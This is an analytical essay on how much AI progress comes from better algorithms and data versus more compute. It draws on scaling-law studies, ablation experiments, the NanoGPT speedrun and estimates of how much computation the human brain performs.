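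Followers also know that a result is possible, and may know something about how the leader achieved it. These advantages make catch-up faster than progress at the frontier. Adding compute may also improve results less at the frontier, which would make better algorithms especially valuable there. Frontier progress is much harder to measure, because we would need to know how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

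This limits what the catch-up rate can contribute to the training claim. If the rate is 20 a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train can be matched a year later with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which many more organisations can afford. But nobody has yet trained a model with human-level intelligence, so we don't have a starting amount of compute to divide by 20.

The catch-up rate is even weaker evidence about the claim on running models. Scher used each model's score at its highest level of reasoning effort and did not count the compute the model used to answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth as much compute to train as its larger predecessor, but it cost more to run on the benchmarks because it produced many more tokens at a similar price per token.

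### Separating the effect of compute from the effect of time

All these estimates depend on knowing how much of an improvement came from compute. Suppose that every developer used four times as much compute each year and that scores rose by 11 points a year. If k is 10, compute explains 6 of the 11 points and better methods explain 5, so the yearly factor is 3.2, as before. If k is 5, compute explains only 3 points and better methods explain 8, so the factor is 40. Both values of k fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

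Real records are less uniform, because some people train small models long after others have trained large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* relied on this variation to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, although it lists as a limitation that the two tend to improve together. Whitfill (2025) describes a problem this variation causes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The earlier study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, but some are ahead of others, and developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

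The error can go in either direction. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the fitted curve attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they are winning anyway, the curve understates the effect of data and overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much the developers' methods differ.

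Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. When researchers train models of different sizes with the same algorithm, they find an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on the loss, and developers' choices cannot distort that result. The exponent in the 2024 study is about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the estimated progress about nine times slower. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed for a given performance would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

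That would completely change the conclusion, but Whitfill offers it only as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. The Rosetta Stone paper reduces the problem by measuring the effect of compute within model families that share a method, but this is also why it depends on so few models.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a lead author of both studies, accepted that Whitfill's objection could be devastating. He still thinks that progress is fast, and his best guess for all kinds of training is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. One of his reasons is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although the two models used about the same training compute. Ho converts the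 difference into a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. The conversion still needs a curve that relates compute to scores, but a larger training run can't explain the improvement itself.

Others doubt that a single exponential rate describes the process. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources have put the halving time at six to eight months, but argues that they measured different things. It says much of the work is fitting software to particular chips and model sizes. Developers have to redo this whenever the hardware changes, and each round can save only so much, so the savings don't multiply year after year.

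### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years apart. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs do not differ enough to explain it. One possible explanation is that some gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found in training experiments. Another is that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

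Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on largely unselected web text. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text that other models have written for training. Millidge also saw signs that changes to the algorithms themselves were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024. The statistical studies cannot settle how much each contributes, because a model that reaches a given score with half as much text may have a better algorithm or better text.

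Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to compare the effects of better data and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was that of the open model OLMo-2. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With up to 10^19 FLOP per run, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

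Those gains would multiply to 44. But when Patel and Han compared the oldest recipe and data with the newest of both, they found a total gain of only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores on one grid of models. The smaller combined gain suggests that either the improvements overlap or the measurements are noisy. Better data did more than better recipes in these runs.

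The experiment used tiny models, and data quality may matter less for large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from both poor and good text. Patel and Han also think that compute savings are the wrong measure of what better recipes achieved. Training tends to break down as models grow, because the adjustments to the parameters become extremely large or vanish, or because the machine runs out of memory. Much of the research on models went into preventing these failures. A change that prevents them might save no compute at 10^19 FLOP and still be necessary for a run a million times larger. In that case, software and hardware are both necessary, and any method that divides the credit between them will give a misleading answer.

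Data counts as software in this debate, so these results don't change the total for software, but they do change what we can infer from it about missing ideas. If most of the savings came from cleaner text, the older algorithms were less wasteful than a factor of 22,000 implies. Producing good data also takes hardware. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* (2026), Idahl cites efficiency gains of 6 to 9 times from selecting, filtering and generating data, and argues that open projects should use at least 80% of their compute for this work. The usual count of training compute excludes this work, so part of the apparent saving is compute that developers have moved from training to data preparation.

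### Reasoning models and GPT-5

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. o1 did far better than GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, although the extra training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg expressed this improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. They fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models, used it to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, and divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o. The gain was about ninefold on a test of difficult science questions. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, it was typically around tenfold, but this estimate is very uncertain.

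The gain comes partly from the new training and partly from letting the model write more before it answers. Ho and Berg estimated the two parts separately using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning, and found them about equal. Extended reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so about half of the gain saves training compute by using much more compute at inference.

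The benefit also varies with the task. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. The largest gains are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. Benchmarks contain many such tasks, so benchmark results may overstate how much reasoning helps on other tasks.

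These methods changed how OpenAI trained GPT-5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The exact amounts of compute are not public, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

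GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the Rosetta Stone scale. If ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to get the same improvement from scale alone. The comparison favors GPT-5, which uses more compute on each answer, but the result is strong evidence that the best available system can improve without a larger training run.

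OpenAI's choice of a smaller run for its next main model, after it had already carried out a larger one, also bears on the marginal claim. At that moment, OpenAI seems to have expected more from a newer method than from scaling up the old one. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably return to larger runs. Post-training also uses chips and can be scaled up, so OpenAI was choosing between two ways of using its compute. We can't infer from its choice whether its next dollar would have done more good spent on researchers or on chips.

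## Training experiments that test whether better algorithms need more compute

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with published records by training old and new kinds of model themselves, as long as the models are small. Gundlach and colleagues did this to find out which inventions make up the 22,000-fold gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. If that gain came from many improvements that each save the same share of compute in runs of any size, small models should show most of it.

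In small models, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than tenfold. They think most of the rest came from two changes that save much more compute in large runs than in small ones: replacing LSTMs with transformers, and finding a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time. It updates a fixed-size record after each token, so it must finish one token before starting the next. A transformer uses attention, which compares each token directly with the earlier ones in the passage and calculates how much weight to give each. During training, it can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length.

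A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2 for ten times the compute, and trained Chinchilla this way. Later studies found that Kaplan's team erred partly because their models were so small.

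### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it becomes. Gundlach and colleagues ran one on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

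| What the component does | Newer version | Older version | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| Adjusts the parameters during training | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marks the position of each token | Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
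| Transforms the signal inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Changes the size of the adjustments over time | Cosine schedule | Inverse square root schedule | Less than 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than the separate gains multiplied together. Going back to older versions of everything except the optimiser (the second row) should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55 by that calculation, but the measured factor was 1.33. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. An experiment that replaces one part at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each part contributed.

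These measurements are fairly rough. Fitting curves to many training runs gives 7.9 and 1.33, while comparing individual runs gives 5.9 and 2.7. Even with generous estimates from other studies for the gains from mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, the total gain for small models is about 76, which is 290 times less than 22,000.

### How the gain grows with compute

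Gundlach and colleagues then trained families of transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. For each family, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted the irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a scaling law. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

That difference looks small, but it has a large effect. Halving the removable part of the loss multiplies the compute needed by 2^(1/α):

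LSTM: 2^(1/0.067) ≈ 31,000
Transformer: 2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700

Suppose a transformer starts out needing a tenth of the LSTM's compute. Once the removable loss has halved, it needs only about 1/180 of the LSTM's compute, although neither design has changed.

The measured gap widened in the same way. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times less to bring it down to 2.5. The first figure is the same measurement as the combined gain above, since 3.4 plus 1.9 is 5.3. The second also seems to involve some extrapolation, because by the published fit an LSTM needs nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach 2.5, several times more than the largest LSTM probably used.

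The other changes tested, including changing the optimiser, had little effect on the exponent. Transformers with the older components had an exponent of 0.089.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's, rather than measuring it in an experiment. They assumed that Chinchilla's scaling law was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's recipe. By their formula, the waste is negligible at 10^19 FLOP, but Chinchilla's recipe cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24.

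Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute used for notable models in 2023. Extending their fitted curves to that point, they estimate a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers that follow Kaplan's recipe, 3.7 from Chinchilla's recipe and 2.6 from everything else, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts that they took from other studies. The combined gain is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the gain are usually calculated from their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88%.

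The remaining factor of 6.5 between their estimate and 22,000 could come from better data, many small improvements they did not test, or errors in the exponents. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, algorithms might have improved by a factor of about 20 over the whole period. Moore's law would deliver a factor of about 32 in ten years, so at that scale hardware improved faster than algorithms.

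### Progress compared with what?

When an algorithm's gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Suppose developers stop inventing things and train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. A study that used LSTMs as its baseline would still report rapid algorithmic progress, with the compute-equivalent gain growing by about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as performance improves. If the baseline were an ordinary dense transformer, the gain would stay at a factor of 2, and the study would report no progress.

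The statistical studies treat improvement in methods as a function of time. But training compute grew quickly over the same years, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at increasing scale. If so, progress would have been much slower without new chips. Economists' models of automated research, in which software improves while the stock of chips stays fixed, depend partly on whether Gundlach and colleagues are right.

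### How far to trust the extrapolation

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, an Nvidia model from 2017. By the usual rule, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. Over that range, a small error in an exponent changes the estimate greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so the study is much stronger evidence that the gain grows with scale than it is for any particular size of gain.

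The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. When they dropped one setting that an earlier study had recommended, a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They also traced each error back through only 32 tokens when training the LSTMs, while the transformers learned from passages of 128 tokens, which may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. But they did tune the learning rate separately for each family, and a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used.

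Results from larger models offer a partial check. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, re-examined the translation tests in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The best earlier English-to-French system used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a transformer that did at least as well used 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. A second comparison gives a factor of about 50. The fitted curves predict a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, which is higher, but not drastically so given that translation is a different task. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech. However, several other studies have found that changing the architecture or the optimiser hardly affects the scaling exponent.

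Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data. Patel and Han's experiments, described earlier, tested data only up to 10^19 FLOP, and the benefit of a dataset can also depend on scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a large and varied dataset called the Pile gave worse results than OpenWebText, an older dataset of only about 9 billion tokens. Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better in larger runs, where a small dataset would run out of new text.

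Scale-dependent changes may matter even more than the 88% implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. One other study estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, another estimates 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and both find that the gain grows with compute. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Forethought also suspects that the gain from training models to reason depends on scale, since a model too weak to find any correct answers has nothing to learn from, but nobody has measured this effect cleanly.

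### Advances that work at any scale

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the developer uses enough compute. Using published results, they estimate gains of about 1.7 each for two compute-independent advances, rotary encoding and layer normalisation. They estimate larger gains for compute-dependent advances: 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts and 20 to 50 for the transformer.

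They then tested several of these advances by training small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory when the model runs. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as standard attention but moves less data around the chip, so it should save time without saving FLOP. In the table, a figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

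| Change to the baseline | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two rows partly fit the theory. Both methods harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one, but the experiment stopped before either showed a benefit. The other rows fit less well. A compute-independent gain should stay about the same, yet the combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The published figures are also inconsistent. At the larger size, both attention methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should have been above 1.

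The experiment can't establish a trend because it tested only two model sizes, and they were close together. It does show that some improvements help small models, and Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models would keep improving even if computing power stopped growing. That seems right, but at the larger size the three improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than half, and nobody knows how many similar improvements are left to find.

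The paper also cites DeepSeek-V3, which a company with restricted access to advanced chips trained in 2.8 million chip-hours. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example of better methods making up for weaker hardware, although one of those methods, mixture-of-experts, works best in very large runs.

### The NanoGPT speed records

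A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides the best evidence of how much people can achieve with little compute. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. The fastest time wins. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, examined 77 records by 36 contributors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds, a factor of 31. In June, Wang (2026) reported a new time of 77 seconds.

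Most of this speedup came from existing ideas. By METR's classification, contestants made training about 20 times faster by importing or adapting earlier work, and a further 1.6 times faster with their own inventions. Progress was also uneven. The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Later records relied more on new ideas.

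Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. In a follow-up to the LSTM study, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates that other improvements, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Since many of the ideas date from the years after GPT-2, he spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6 times a year. The LSTM study implies almost the same average rate for runs of 10^18 FLOP, but the two differ for 2019 to 2023, where the speedrun rate implies a gain of 6.8 times and the study's figure is only 2.85. The study may have missed some improvements, and the speedrun includes some tricks that work only at one scale.

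A larger version of GPT-2 has also become much cheaper to train. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it in 2019, while Karpathy could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73 in January 2026. Many of his improvements came from the speedrun. If computing became about ten times cheaper per operation, as Gundlach estimates for 2019 to 2024, then better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips account for the remaining factor of nearly 60.

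The speedrun also gives some support to the training claim. At 40% utilisation, eight H100 chips do about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP in 1.43 minutes. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, could do about 10^12 operations a second, so it might have trained the same model in about three days, or about a month if it ran at a tenth of that speed. People could have trained a language model like the smallest GPT-2 more than twenty years early if somebody had given them the finished program and enough text. That model writes fairly fluent sentences but is far from intelligent.

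Finding the program took much more compute than running it once. The records leave out failed attempts, and there can be a great many of them. The company Prime Intellect reports that its AI agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s, to shorten the training on another track of the contest by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At 40% utilisation, the same search would have taken ASCI Red about 600 years. People search with fewer runs than that, but METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun takes $2,500 of human labour.

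Small experiments can also lead to ideas that work at large scale. Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, was later used to train two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. This counts against any claim that researchers need huge machines to find important ideas. But Muon's inventors already had transformers, and each of their experiments took more computation than a 1970s computer could have done in thousands of years.

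### Small networks on ARC-AGI

Some very small networks have done well on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly applies one network of only 7 million parameters to improve its answer. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version, more than most large language models did at the time.

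Large models have since overtaken the small network. By July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had verified that the best of them scored about 98% on the first version of the test. The comparison is not exact, because the small network's 45% is for a public set of puzzles. The small network also trained on these puzzles and can do nothing else, while the large models can write programs and answer questions about almost any subject.

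The Tiny Recursive Model is good evidence that a narrow kind of reasoning doesn't need billions of parameters, and an old computer could have stored it. But training it took about three days on four H100 chips, which is roughly 10^20 FLOP even if the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed. A computer that did a million operations a second would have needed about three million years.

### What an old machine could have shown

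If the best ideas help only at scale, researchers with small machines would have had trouble recognising them. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for LSTMs and transformers, when extended to less compute, cross at around 10^13 FLOP, and the LSTM does better below that point. A large computer in an AI laboratory of the mid-1970s would have taken almost four months to do that much computation. A researcher who had thought of the transformer could have tried it for months and concluded that it was no improvement. The crossing point is very uncertain, since nobody trained models that small, but Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs were also more efficient at small scale.

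Forethought argues, by contrast, that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM on large machines by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. More compute therefore helps researchers find better software as well as run it.

This counts against the claim that old hardware was sufficient for training. The ideas that later mattered most would have saved researchers in the 1970s little or no compute, so they lacked more than the right ideas. The claim that old hardware was sufficient for running a trained system is unaffected.

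The evidence also comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly, which gave researchers good reason to keep the methods that improve with more compute and drop the others. Gundlach notes that his study chose the improvements that had mattered most historically. If computers had stopped getting faster in 1975, researchers would have had good reason to look for methods that do as much as possible with 10^13 operations, and nobody knows how good those methods would have become.

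## Comparisons with the human brain

None of the programs in these experiments has human-level intelligence, so we can't learn from them how much computation it takes. The human brain is the only working example. It uses about 20 watts, and within a few decades it learns to talk, reason and do science from far less text than a language model is trained on. McCarthy's argument about chess, applied to the brain, implies that computers lack the right method rather than power if they use more computation than a brain and still can't do everything a person can.

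That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The running claim holds only if the brain's work is equivalent to some number of FLOP/s and a computer with that speed can match the brain when given the right program. The training claim also requires that a person's lifetime of learning be a fair measure of the training a machine would need. The waste claim holds only if present machines use more computation than a brain and achieve less with it.

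### Estimating the brain's computation

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. He started from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, which sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so ten million detections a second would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. A version that the Foresight Institute quotes uses weight instead and gets a factor of 75,000, and Moravec rounded the result up to the same total.

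This assumes that a gram of brain does as much useful calculation as a gram of retina, although the two do very different work. It also assumes that the robot programs did everything the retina does.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried several methods and consulted more than 30 experts. The one he relies on most counts the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons through connections called synapses. The estimate is

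FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith puts the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, partly because spikes use energy. By one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. In the simplest model, a spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Allowing up to 100 operations per spike leaves room for learning and more complicated behaviour inside the neuron. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17.

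Carlsmith's other methods are rougher. One scales up from parts of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did. Another compares the brain's internal communication with that of computers, an approach AI Impacts used to estimate 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A third relies on the physical limit that erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power a little under 10^22 erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks the brain's requirement is unlikely to exceed such a limit, but he doesn't consider the argument airtight.

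Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus. They have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

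Even a correct estimate of the brain's computation would not give the minimum needed to match its abilities. Carlsmith compares such an estimate to a count of the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge took 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The difference can be large for a narrow task such as chess. Paul Christiano has pointed out that a program with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play much better than any person.

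### The case for a lower estimate

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. He prefers the lower figures for synapse counts and firing rates, and thinks one operation per spike is enough. He then lowers the estimate by a further factor of about 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a computer chip without imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in one step, but takes vastly longer if it has to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

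In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, although less faithful programs had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The example shows why a detailed simulation can need far more computing power than the task itself. But even the less faithful programs needed a faster machine than the console, and their programmers knew what the console was supposed to do. Nobody understands the brain's methods that well, and Byrnes says he gives the factor of 100 without justification.

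He gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card capable of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run at human speed a system as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. This assumes that researchers spend a few years improving efficiency after they first learn how to build such a system.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of about 1,250 H100 chips. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain holds no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, spread over many redundant synapses. In 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much information would no longer fit in the graphics card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, although Byrnes stands by his overall estimate. A graphics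 card also reaches its peak speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, so a program that works like a brain might use the card inefficiently.

### A lifetime of learning

Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for that long does 10^24 FLOP in all. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in training, or 500 times as much. The result changes a great deal across Carlsmith's range:

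| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Computation in 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |

The largest training runs have probably used more computation than a person does while growing up. The two amounts would be equal if the brain performed 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is just above the top of the range.

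Once trained, however, Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk, it uses 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than even the lowest figure in the table. If today's models use computation less efficiently than a brain, they do so mainly in training.

Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI systems, he cites an estimate of several hundred million for the corresponding ratio. One explanation for the difference is that a network as large as the brain would learn best from millions of years of experience, but people die long before that. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is the main explanation.

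Whether the machines achieve less is also debatable. A language model knows more facts than any person and can write in dozens of languages. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses a different standard: people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence, and AI systems could not. Byrnes thinks people are especially good at working out how to do things they haven't learned to do. The training figures do suggest that present methods are wasteful for that kind of task, but the extra computation has let machines recall more facts than a person could learn in a lifetime.

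### Twenty watts

The brain's low energy use is better evidence about hardware than about software. At peak speed and its maximum power of 700 watts, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, or 35 times as many. If it performs only 10^13 FLOP/s, the chip is nearly three times as efficient.

*Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of learning machines, treats energy use, speed, data efficiency and software as separate measures. The distinction matters for Llama's training, which took 30.8 million chip-hours at 700 watts per chip, or about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours without counting cooling. A brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 10^9 seconds, so the training used almost 4,000 times as much energy. By the central estimate, it did about 38 times as many operations and used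 about 100 times as much energy for each one. A better learning method could remove the factor of 38, but most of the factor of 100 would remain until engineers built more efficient chips.

### Evolution's share of the training

Evolution gives a newborn's brain a layout, rules for learning and a set of drives. If evolution counts as part of training, childhood is only the last stage of a much longer process.

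Ajeya Cotra tried to measure that longer run in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which had also published Carlsmith's. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, the foundation had asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra estimated the training compute that transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological quantities she called anchors. As Epoch AI explains, the lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor is the computation that all nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra put evolution's total at about 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times a human lifetime. Her figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which repeating evolution would also require.

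One reply is that evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space Llama's parameters take up. That is far too little to set 10^14 synapses individually, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. *Foom & Doom 1* adds that people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

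The genome's size limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much search it took to find that information. A random 100-bit password fits in 13 bytes, yet guessing it could take about 10^30 attempts. The information in the genome may also be unusually valuable. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses how genes could encode abstract reward functions, the signals that tell a learner which outcomes are good. A few well-chosen rewards might take up very little DNA and still save a child years of learning.

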